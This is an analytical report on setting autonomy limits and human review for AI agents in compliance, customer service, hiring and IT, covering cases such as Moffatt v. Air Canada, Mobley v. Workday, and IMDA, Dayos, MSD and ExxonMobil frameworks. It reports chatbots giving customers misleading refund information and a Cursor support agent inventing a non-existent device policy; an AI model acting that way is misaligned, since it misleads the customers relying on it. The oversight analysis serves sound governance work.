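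Sampling requires the agent to record why it closed each alert. JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports* notes that, according to FinCEN, the law does not require a bank to document a decision not to file a report. But the manual for federal examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, tells them to follow an alert through the entire process. An analyst can explain a closure from memory, at least for a while. If an agent leaves no record, the bank may be unable to reconstruct the agent's reasons and would have to investigate the alert again to check the closure.

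### OCBC's source-of-wealth memos

OCBC, a large Singaporean bank, gives its agents much less authority in another part of compliance. Its private bank, Bank of Singapore, has to establish how wealthy customers made their money. Employees used to compile this history from tax filings, company reports, property documents and dividend statements. According to a case study published by IMDA, agents now extract the information and draft a source-of-wealth memo that follows the bank's guidelines and benchmarks. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting, drafting or checking, and runs only when a set workflow triggers it. The agents cannot accept a customer or make any credit or risk decision. People review their work at critical points and approve the final memo.

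Prior review makes more sense for a memo about one rich customer than for routine alerts. The memo takes a long time to compile, so checking a draft instead of compiling one from scratch can still save most of the work. The bank may also keep the customer for decades, and a wrong decision could let millions of dollars of criminal money into the financial system.

One of the reviews comes after the agents have assessed the financial documents but before the memo is final. This timing matters because a well-written memo can hide an error in the figures behind it. Suppose a customer says that most of his $15 million came from selling a company for $12 million, but he owned only 40% of it. If an agent counts the whole price as his, the memo will overstate his proceeds by $7.2 million and appear to explain most of his wealth. A reviewer will probably catch the error by comparing the figure with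 the sale contract, but might miss it by reading only the finished memo.

The alert-closing agent removes alerts from the queue without giving a reviewer anything to question. OCBC's agents draft memos for review, so they could make more mistakes and still be safer, provided that the reviewers check the memos properly.

### Do compliance staff review too much?

A bank may review far more than these calculations justify if its staff expect blame for missing a criminal but not for working slowly. *Suspicious Activity Governance*, by the advisory firm Doeren Mayhew, lists civil fines of up to $100,000 for each failure to file a warranted report and says individuals can face criminal penalties, including up to five years in prison.

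Many banks used to re-examine a customer every 90 days after filing a report. In October 2025, the agencies said that the law doesn't require these separate reviews. Doeren Mayhew considers it legitimate to continue them anyway, given these penalties. Apart from the penalties, it argues that a bank can hardly know which monitoring is useless without doing some of it. That is a good reason to re-examine a sample of these customers, but not all of them.

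Officials also think that fear of penalties discourages banks from using AI. FinCEN's April proposal seeks to remove disincentives to adopting it and to manage "perceived enforcement risks", according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* says that effective use of AI could count in a bank's favour. According to Alessa's *Reducing False Positives With AI*, John Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, told a compliance conference that regulators shouldn't penalise teams for past gaps that a new AI system uncovers. Without that assurance, managers who suspect that their old system missed hundreds of cases have a reason not to install a better one.

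Institutions do get blamed for delay, so the other half of the objection is mostly wrong. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) notes that authorities have imposed penalties in many cases over the past two decades for late reports as well as missing ones. Bank staff may even be under pressure to work quickly. The consultancy EY observes in *Rethinking transaction monitoring for AML* that managers measure success by how quickly staff close alerts, and that investigators spend their time clearing queues instead of analysing complex cases.

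Banks rarely suffer for reviewing or reporting an innocent customer. American law generally protects them from lawsuits over suspicious activity reports, and the customer bears the inconvenience if the bank freezes or closes an account. A bank that fears both misses and delay, but not false alarms, is likely to set its monitoring system to flag almost everything and then review each alert too quickly.

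If that is the problem, an agent could reduce the number of missed cases even though it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose analysts spend 30 minutes on each of 10,000 alerts and catch 85% of the 200 suspicious cases, missing 30. If the agent closes 6,000 alerts, including four suspicious cases, the analysts can spend 75 minutes on each of the remaining 4,000 in the same 5,000 hours. If the extra time raises their catch rate to 95%, they miss about 10 of the 196 suspicious cases they review. Adding the agent's four brings the total to about 14, down from 30.

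A compliance manager might still reject the agent because she would have to answer for its four misses, while nobody has counted the 30 that analysts missed. Before she decides, the bank should have senior investigators recheck a sample of the alerts its analysts closed, using the same test it would apply to the agent.

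## Customer service and hiring: errors paid for by other people

A customer service department can save money by giving wrong answers. If a retailer's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can't return a $150 coat, the retailer keeps her money, and she may never learn that the answer was wrong. Recruiters also lose little when software rejects a good applicant, because they can usually hire someone else just as good. Managers in both departments could stay well within a risk tolerance that suits their budgets while other people lose a great deal. A department's tolerance is therefore a poor guide to how much review these decisions need.

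### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The airline offers lower fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. Its chatbot said customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two tickets and applied for a partial refund within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy doesn't allow claims after the trip. An employee later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

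Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but Rivers didn't accept that as a defence because customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

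He awarded Moffatt C$812.02. Of this, C$650.88 was the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the fares for bereaved travellers, and the rest was interest and tribunal fees.

The decision leaves companies some room to defend themselves. Air Canada didn't submit the contract terms it relied on or explain what kind of software the chatbot was, so a company that did both might have a stronger defense. Negligence also depends on how much care a company takes, so one that tests its chatbot thoroughly may not be liable for every wrong answer. When the company isn't liable, the customer bears the loss.

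Even when the company is liable, it pays only if the customer pursues the claim. If one misled customer in 50 did so and won C$812, each misleading answer would cost the airline about C$16 on average, although it costs a customer C$650. If checking an answer costs C$5 and catches 80% of errors, an airline that counts only its own losses should check answers when more than 38% of them are wrong. If it counted the customers' losses, that threshold would fall to about 1%. The service team may not notice the C$16 if the award comes out of the legal department's budget.

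No one will read every chatbot reply before it goes out, but the retailer can test for wrong answers that the chatbot gives everyone, much as it would check an email template. It could ask the chatbot its customers' hundred most common policy questions whenever the software or the policy changes, and compare the answers with the written policy. It could also promise to honour whatever the chatbot tells customers, up to $500. The service department would then pay for the chatbot's false promises, so its tolerance for errors would be a much better guide to what the chatbot should be allowed to do without review.

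Companies bear more of the loss when customers tell each other about the answers they get. A bereaved traveller buying two plane tickets is unlikely to meet anyone who got the same answer, but users of software can easily share theirs online. In April 2025, users of the code editor Cursor were being logged out when they switched computers. One of them asked why, and an AI support agent invented a policy that allowed only one device per subscription. The reply spread online, some users said they were cancelling, and a co-founder apologised and said that no such policy existed.

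### Refund limits

Companies can limit an agent's refunds in much the same way as its payments. IMDA gives a payment above a set amount as an example of a step that needs approval. In its 2025 guide to building agents, OpenAI recommends that companies have a person oversee actions such as large refunds until they have more confidence in the agent.

The retailer can use the formula for payments to set an initial limit on refunds without review. If 2% of the refunds its agent would grant are wrong, a check costs $4 and catches 80% of the wrong ones, and the retailer never gets the money back, the limit is 4/(0.02 × 0.8), or $250. The agent could refund a $150 coat by itself, but a person would have to approve a $600 refund. The retailer would also need to track each customer's total refunds, or someone could get around the limit by making repeated small claims.

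This limit protects only the retailer. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, it pays out nothing, so the limit doesn't apply. Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong and each wrong one costs a customer $150. The average loss is $7.50 per refusal, and a $4 check on each refusal that catches 80% of the errors would save customers an average of $6. The check is worth making, but the service department would see only a $4 expense and more refunds to pay.

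Refusals therefore need their own rule. The retailer could have a person confirm every refusal, or let customers appeal to a person. Appeals cost less because staff review only the refusals that customers dispute, but they don't help customers who believe the agent when it wrongly refuses them. They also favour persistent people. Moffatt, for example, had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and waited 15 months for a decision.

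Some general advice about agents works badly for refunds. IMDA suggests that systems deny an action by default when the human approver is unreachable. This is sensible for a payment to an unknown supplier, but with refunds it leaves customers without their money because the retailer is short of staff, and gives the retailer little reason to hire more. Paying small claims automatically if nobody has reviewed them within three days would shift the cost of delay to the retailer.

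IMDA also lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. Applied literally, this would require a person to approve every chat reply, and IMDA says that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale. A service department could reasonably require approval only for replies that commit the company to something unusual or turn down a customer's claim.

### Why nobody notices a wrongly rejected applicant

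Suppose 500 people apply for a job at the retailer. Its software rejects 450 of them, including 20 who would have done the job as well as the person hired. The retailer loses almost nothing, because it still fills the job. But if it hires someone unsuitable, the manager will notice within weeks and the recruiter may get the blame. A recruiter who considers only these consequences will worry about the people she lets through and never look at the 450 who were rejected.

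The applicants can't tell her about the mistake because they don't know about it. Each gets a standard email or hears nothing. Even a long run of rejections is weak evidence of a mistake. If every application had a 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who sent 100 would be rejected every time through bad luck alone.

Isolated, random hiring errors roughly cancel out across applicants, because the job one person loses goes to another. They don't cancel out when many employers use similar software that rejects the same person everywhere, or when the errors fall mainly on one group. If software passed 12% of applicants under 40 and 8% of older ones, no individual applicant could see the difference, but anyone with 10,000 results and the applicants' ages could find it easily.

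### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruiting software to more than 11,500 organisations, is testing who should answer for such errors. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers.

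Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. Once, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers decide whom to reject.

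In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. If a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out everyone from historically Black colleges, and the employers didn't know, it appeared to her that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination without agent liability. She also saw no legal reason to treat software differently from a person who does the same work. Workday's attempt to blame its customers failed, as Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot had, although Lin was deciding only whether the case could continue.

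In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026, she confirmed that job applicants can sue under the federal age discrimination law over disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she let applicants nationwide pursue claims under California law (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*).

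The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue together. The plaintiffs asked for class certification in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

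Workday argues that there is no single practice for the court to judge. Two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If Lin agrees, applicants may have to sue one by one, each over a job they might not have got anyway. Few would bother, so most would bear the losses themselves.

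The applicants also have trouble measuring the error rate. According to Workday, the data they obtained doesn't include ages, so their expert didn't analyse age. Workday may have measured the errors in its own bias tests, but Law360 (2026) reported in June that it doesn't have to hand those over because attorney-client privilege protects them.

### X0PA's two checkpoints

X0PA, another company that sells AI recruiting software, has recruiters and hiring managers approve the shortlist and make the final selection, according to IMDA's case study. The software gives them matching scores and the reasons for its rankings, and they can override it. X0PA also trains them to recognise likely failures. Its agents may misread an unusual career path or assess someone with little recorded history less reliably, and its interview agents may miss context.

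These checkpoints are much better at preventing bad hires than wrong rejections. The final selection excludes applicants who were rejected earlier, and the shortlisting check helps them only if the recruiter reads applications that the software ranked low. If she reads only the top 50 and approves 30, she has checked none of the software's rejections. Applicants with unusual careers, whom X0PA warns about, may well be near the bottom of the list. IMDA gives no figures for how often recruiters override the software or shortlist someone it ranked low.

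The retailer could read a random 50 of her 450 rejected applications. If 20 of the 450 were good, she would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of them in the sample. At five minutes each, the 50 would take just over four hours. Mixing them with shortlisted applications and hiding the scores would keep the software's ratings from influencing her judgment.

### What the law counts as human involvement

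Legislators have limited recruiters' choice by requiring a minimum level of human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

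A decision still falls under Article 22 if the human review is only a token gesture. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, scoring a job applicant may count as a decision if recruiters nearly always follow the score.

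The EU's AI Act places more emphasis on whether a person could intervene. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. Employers will then have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers must design the software so that these people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act doesn't require anyone to approve each rejection, so a trained recruiter who monitors the system may be enough.

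California's privacy rules cover automated decisions only when they are made without human involvement. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) set 1 January 2026 as the date the rules took effect, and the National Law Review reports that businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions. From then on, an employer that lets software make hiring decisions must tell applicants beforehand and give them access to information about how it used the software. It must also let them opt out, with some exceptions, including one for employers that offer an appeal to a person.

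None of this applies if a human reviewer is sufficiently involved. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the three conditions for this. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who clicks "reject" 450 times in ten minutes fails the second condition, and would probably fail the European test for the same reason.

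This gives employers a reason to add a reviewer. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, points out that a tool with human review may avoid the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency defends the narrow scope by arguing that decisions without human involvement are riskier. But applicants can't see whether the review is genuine. If an employer wrongly believes that its recruiter's clicks count as analysis, it won't send the notice that might have prompted an applicant to ask.

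California has a stricter rule for dismissals. Under Senate Bill 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). Employers must also give the worker a written notice and the name of someone who can explain the decision. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's chamber of commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

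A reviewer who has to find separate evidence can't simply agree with the software. But extending the rule to hiring would take a lot of work. An employer already has a file on a worker it wants to dismiss, while a recruiter with 500 applicants would have to telephone them or their referees. Applicants therefore get weaker protection than employees, even though a dismissed worker at least knows what happened and can complain.

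### When people do no better

Human review helps only if people make better decisions than the software, and they often don't. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada before travelling, and the tribunal saw no evidence that the employee explained whether customers could claim the lower fare afterwards. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Human recruiters gave about 50% more callbacks to CVs with white-sounding names than to similar ones with Black-sounding names. Requiring a recruiter to confirm every rejection could bring back the prejudice that an employer bought the software to avoid.

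Software is also easier to test for bias than recruiters are. The retailer could run a thousand CVs through its screening tool, change only the names or graduation dates, and run them again the same afternoon. Recruiters would notice if they were given the same CVs twice. An employer that tests its software this way and corrects the bias it finds may treat applicants more fairly than one that has a tired recruiter read everything.

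Mandatory review also delays people who are entitled to a quick answer. Of 1,000 refunds that the retailer's agent would grant, 980 are correct. If every refund waits two days for approval, 980 customers get their money two days late so that reviewers can stop 16 of the 20 wrong refunds.

Having a person confirm only the refusals avoids most of this delay, because the only customers who wait are those who would otherwise be refused. Hiring can't work quite like this, because shortlist places are limited and choosing one applicant means rejecting another. Employers would do better to test the software for bias, check a sample of its rejections and let applicants ask for a person to look again.

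## How companies turn risk assessments into permitted autonomy

A company that runs dozens of agents will rarely know the error rate and error cost of every action they take. It can instead sort agents or actions into a few levels, based on how bad a mistake would be and how easily someone could undo it, without calculating a break-even rate for each action. Singapore's regulator has published a list of risk factors for this purpose, ExxonMobil grades what a system can do separately from what it is allowed to do, and two researchers have proposed a numerical score for banks.

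### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA treats an agent's risk as a combination of how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026, lists factors that affect each:

| Factors that increase the harm | Factors that make errors more likely |
|---|---|
| The domain tolerates few errors, or important processes depend on the agent | The agent plans its own work instead of following a set procedure |
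| The agent can see sensitive data | The task has many steps or needs careful analysis |
| It can reach outside systems, and so leak data or disrupt them | It reads outside material, which may contain hostile instructions |
| It can change data as well as read it, or has a wide range of tools | Another company supplies or runs it |
| Its actions are hard to reverse | It is part of a complex system, such as a group of agents |

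Of the risk factors, the domain's tolerance of error depends most directly on the business function. In IMDA's example, an agent that carries out financial transactions needs to be more accurate than one that summarises internal meetings. Most of the other factors depend on what the agent can see and do, and could be the same in marketing as in legal.

Restoring old data does not always reverse an action. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to undo if it creates obligations, as a sale or a contract does. The retailer can correct a wrong price on its website in seconds, but it may have to honour orders placed in the meantime.

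A company has to propose a level of autonomy before it can assess the risk, because autonomy itself makes errors more likely. If the risk is too high, the company has to add controls or reduce the autonomy, then assess the risk again. IMDA leaves each company to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It gives no weights or cut-offs, so two careful assessors could reach different answers about the same agent.

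IMDA is more specific about when a person should approve an action. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and also for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Checkpoints for unusual behaviour can catch errors that a fixed limit would miss. If a supplier normally bills the retailer $90 a month, an invoice for $900 is worth checking even though it is far below the $2,500 approval limit.

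Users can also set their own checkpoints, for example by requiring approval for purchases above an amount they choose. That works well when they are spending their own money. Inside a company, the employer bears the losses, but each employee would set checkpoints according to her own risk tolerance, so the company should let employees tighten its limits but not loosen them.

Approval can also take different forms. A yes or no is enough to let an agent open a database, but it may be better for a reviewer to edit a complicated plan before the agent carries it out. For high-risk actions, the company can require the reviewer to give written reasons.

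Singapore may soon revise this advice. In October 2026, the government said it was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

One of IMDA's case studies is about Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software. Dayos replaced its own system for handling employees' IT requests, known as tickets, with an AI agent. The change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

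| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms the solution. A reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the list of ledger accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
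| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases of new software | Nothing |

Dayos's questions cover most of the break-even rule. Severity and reversibility determine the cost of an error, and whether review is feasible depends on its cost and the share of errors it catches. But none of them covers how often the agent makes mistakes.

The error rate matters little for the cheapest tickets. If a wrong answer about a ticket's status costs $30, and a $10 check would catch 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile only if more than about 42% of the answers are wrong. The error rate matters more in the middle tier. If a wrong change to the ledger accounts costs $2,000 and an engineer's check costs $50, approval is worth its cost only if more than about 3% of the changes are wrong. Dayos would have to test the agent to find out whether its error rate is above or below 3%.

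In October 2026, Singapore launched a starter kit for testing AI agents after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit checks which tools an agent uses, what data it accesses and what decisions it makes.

The tiers also depend on how ticket types are defined. Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3, but granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions. Requests for access to a shared calendar and to the payroll system probably belong in different tiers, even if both have the same label.

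A password reset can be easier to reverse than its consequences. If the agent locks an employee out by mistake, it can reset her password again. But if an impostor asks for the reset, he could copy confidential files before anyone notices. He would also confirm that the agent had solved his problem, and a later audit would come too late to protect the files. An agent that resets passwords therefore needs a reliable way to verify who is asking.

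Dayos has a commercial interest in these results. The press release that repeats the percentages also offers the basic version of the same software for $60,000 a year (Dayos, 2026). A later announcement in Vietnam Investment Review, *Dayos launches Athena as Oracle, Workday AMS replacement*, says instead that the agent resolves 60% of Tier 1 tickets by itself. If Tier 1 makes up 60% of all tickets, that is only 36% of the total. The difference may just be loose wording, but neither version includes an error rate.

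The percentages also measure the number of tickets, not potential losses. If a mistake with a security change costs a thousand times as much as a mistake with a password, the 10% of tickets that are off-limits to the agent could account for nearly all of the risk. Dayos says it will reconsider some of these exclusions as safeguards improve.

### MSD's five levels of agency

MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts whole agents, rather than their tasks, into five levels. According to IMDA, the company considers what an agent may do, what data it can use and how closely people oversee it.

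The level determines how much scrutiny an agent gets before MSD deploys it. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick review, and those in the middle go through MSD's existing AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels also go to the team responsible for the company's overall computer systems, with testing where appropriate. Before MSD permits the highest levels, it wants software that enforces its policies while an agent runs. It was still building that software in May 2026.

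Dayos's tiers determine who must approve an action, while MSD's levels determine who must approve the agent itself. A company needs both kinds of approval, because a committee that approves a purchasing agent can't stop a bad order the agent places months later.

MSD also limits the agents that come with software it buys from other companies. By default, each agent can work only within its supplier's product, because the supplier may not have tested what happens when the agent acts on other systems. If the retailer did the same, an agent in its accounting software could match invoices but not read the legal department's email. That would limit any damage from the agent without requiring anyone to approve each match.

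### ExxonMobil's levels of capability and permission

An experienced accountant may be capable of approving a $100,000 payment but still need her director's signature. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to AI at ExxonMobil, where they work. They grade each system separately for capability, from C1 to C5, and for allowed autonomy, from A1 to A5.

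| Level | What the system can do (C) | What the system may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results when called | Perform a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people make decisions | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | Carry out a series of steps under supervision |
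| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work towards a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving the steps |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | Make and carry out decisions within a policy, without human intervention |

A flowchart joins the two scales. Reviewers start with the system's capability, which limits its autonomy, so a C3 system can have at most A3. If they then find the risk unacceptable, they consider lower levels of autonomy, down to A1. If even A1 is too risky, which is rare, the team must redesign the system before deploying it.

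The flowchart puts the questions in a sensible order but doesn't show how to answer the hardest one, which is whether a risk is acceptable. ExxonMobil decides this with the questionnaires and trained advisers it already used for other AI systems. Zheng and colleagues tell other companies to use their own risk assessments, or to set some up. They expect most agents to operate at A1 to A3.

### Why two ExxonMobil agents run below their ceilings

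ExxonMobil uses one system to repair gaps in live sensor data from drilling. When an employee asks for a repair, a coordinating agent sends one sub-agent to find the gaps, another to work out the cause from the logs, and a third to start a job that fills in the missing data. Each sub-agent would be a C3 by itself, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the agents can break down a goal and pursue it.

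ExxonMobil chose A3 for this system, which lets the agents act but has a person approve the consequential steps and monitor the results. It chose this level because a badly run repair job can corrupt other systems that use the data, or make the data worse without anyone noticing, but staff can check repairs against reliable records and reverse bad ones. The agents' chains of reasoning are also only three or four steps long. ExxonMobil could also have chosen A4, with nobody supervising the steps, or A2, with the agents recommending repairs and people running them.

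Staff can undo a faulty data repair only after someone notices the error. If the system fills a gap with false pressure readings, they can restore the original data in minutes, but an engineer may already have used the false readings to make a decision.

The other system advises engineers at oil and gas wells, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It searches reports and operating procedures, interprets drawings and calculates what size equipment a well needs. The coordinating agent passes each question to a specialist instead of planning a larger project, so Zheng and colleagues rate the system C3.

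Its ceiling is A3, but ExxonMobil allows it only A2, so it advises and people make every consequential decision. The engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and interpreting those conclusions often takes experience that nobody has written down. Mistakes can endanger people, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

At A2, an engineer can reject bad advice before anyone acts on it. But if engineers can't check a conclusion independently, they will probably catch fewer of its errors. They may therefore catch the smallest share of errors where errors do the most damage. ExxonMobil tries to make up for this by checking the system's reasoning with fixed rules and physical calculations before an engineer decides.

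The amount of review can vary widely within A3. Zheng and colleagues require human approval, a way for someone to reverse the action, or some other way to limit the damage, so one A3 agent might need approval for everything it does and another for nothing. An accountant who knows that the retailer's payment agent is at A3 still wouldn't know whether she will see a payment before the money leaves.

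The capability ceiling is also too strict for some simple tasks. A bank's standing order cannot reason, but it pays the rent every month and nobody needs to approve each payment. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may warrant more freedom if its task is narrow enough, but their table allows a C1 system no more than A1.

### A numerical score for banks

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for ranking a bank's agents by risk. It has three inputs:

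- Impact (I) runs from 1 to 10 and measures the most harm a wrong output could do. Looking up information scores 1, advising a person who makes important decisions scores 5, and making trades or credit decisions without human confirmation scores 10. The head of the business line assigns the score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it.
- Autonomy (A) runs from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 2, actions go ahead after a delay unless someone intervenes. At 3, a person reviews the logs daily, at 4 she sees only exceptions, and at 5 nobody reviews individual actions. Narayanan and Nagaraj don't say who assigns this score.
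- Tool complexity (T) is the sum of weights for the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20. A tool that reads internal data adds 0.5, one that reads external data adds 1, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5 and one that makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers, adds 5. Software can find the tools in the agent's configuration files.

The full formula is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T.

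The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20, or 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. In one example, an agent that carries out trades has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool complexity of 13. Its score is 0.6 × (10 × 5) + 0.4 × 13, or 35.2, so it is in Tier 1.

The tier determines how thoroughly the bank tests an agent before using it. For Tier 1, the bank must attack the agent with hostile instructions, try extreme inputs for every tool and collect at least 500 samples of its reasoning. For Tier 3, the bank only has to check the overall pattern of its outputs.

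Autonomy is one of the formula's inputs, so a bank can't use the formula alone to decide how much autonomy to permit. The bank could calculate the score at each level of autonomy. An agent with an impact of 9 and a tool complexity of 12 scores 10.2 if a person approves every action, 21.0 if someone reads the logs daily and 31.8 if nobody reviews individual actions. The bank would still have to decide which of these scores it could tolerate.

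The formula can also lead to too little testing. Suppose an agent has an impact of 9 and four tools for irreversible transactions, which give it the maximum tool complexity of 20. If a person approves every action, the agent scores only 13.4 and gets the lightest tests. The bank would then rely on the approver to catch errors that better tests might have found beforehand.

Adding tools can by itself raise an agent's tier in Narayanan and Nagaraj's scoring system, although they say they have proved that it can't. They show only that tools can't take an agent from zero to Tier 2, because tools add at most 8 points. Few agents start from zero. An agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3 scores 9.0 without any tools. Forty tools for reading internal data would raise its score to 17.0 and put it in Tier 2, even though none of them can change anything.

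The researchers chose the score's weights themselves and demonstrated the score on 17 invented agents in a simulation. Nobody has yet shown that agents with higher scores cause larger losses.

### Can a ranking support this arithmetic?

Multiplying impact by autonomy makes sense only if the numbers measure amounts, so that an impact of 10 is twice as bad as an impact of 5. Narayanan and Nagaraj define the impact scores by description, not in dollars. These descriptions rank the harms but don't measure how much worse one is than another.

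This can change which agent gets the higher tier. Suppose the retailer uses the formula for two agents, each with a tool complexity of 12. One pays suppliers at an autonomy of 2, and the other issues refunds at an autonomy of 3. Everyone agrees that payment errors are worse than refund errors, but two managers choose different numbers to express this.

| Impact scores | Payment agent | Refund agent |
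|---|---|---|
| 8 for payments, 6 for refunds | 14.4 (Tier 3) | 15.6 (Tier 2) |
| 9 for payments, 5 for refunds | 15.6 (Tier 2) | 13.8 (Tier 3) |

The managers agree about the ranking and the facts, but their numbers put the agents in opposite tiers.

A scale from 1 to 10 is also too narrow for the losses companies face. In the retailer's original example, a wrong payment costs 250 times as much as a wrong advert, but the highest impact score is only ten times the lowest.

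The expected loss after review is p × (1 − d) × L, where p is the probability of an error, d is the share of errors reviewers catch, and L is the cost of an error. Multiplying impact by autonomy (I × A) would correctly rank agents that make mistakes equally often if impact were proportional to L and autonomy to the share of errors that get past reviewers. A fifth as many errors would then have to get past reviewers at an autonomy score of 1 as at a score of 5, which is true only if reviewers catch exactly 80% of errors. If they catch 20%, prior review reduces the loss by a fifth, but I × A treats it as reducing the loss by four fifths.

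Taking the highest of several ratings avoids the multiplication. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how AI agents get permission to act, defines the risk of an action as the highest of its ratings for data confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the effects could spread. A wire transfer that nobody can recall would get a high rating even if it involved no confidential data. However, an action with three fairly serious problems is rated no higher than an action with one, and somebody still has to decide whether a 7 for confidentiality is as bad as a 7 for irreversibility.

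A score based on rankings can still help a bank decide which agents to examine first. If the bank has 200 agents and three testers, the testers could start at the top of the list, and misplacing a few agents would do little harm. The bank shouldn't use the same score to decide whether a person must approve a wire transfer, because a one-point disagreement about impact could remove the approval requirement.

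### Should limits attach to the function or the action?

A company could give each business function one level of autonomy, or it could set a level for each kind of action, whichever department takes it.

The main argument for setting AI permissions by business function is that the same action can do very different amounts of harm in different departments. A retailer's marketing and legal departments may use the same tool to send emails. A wrong email to one customer about a sale might cost $0.50, but an email telling a supplier how much the retailer would pay to settle a lawsuit might cost $50,000. A single rule about sending emails would be too strict for marketing or too loose for legal.

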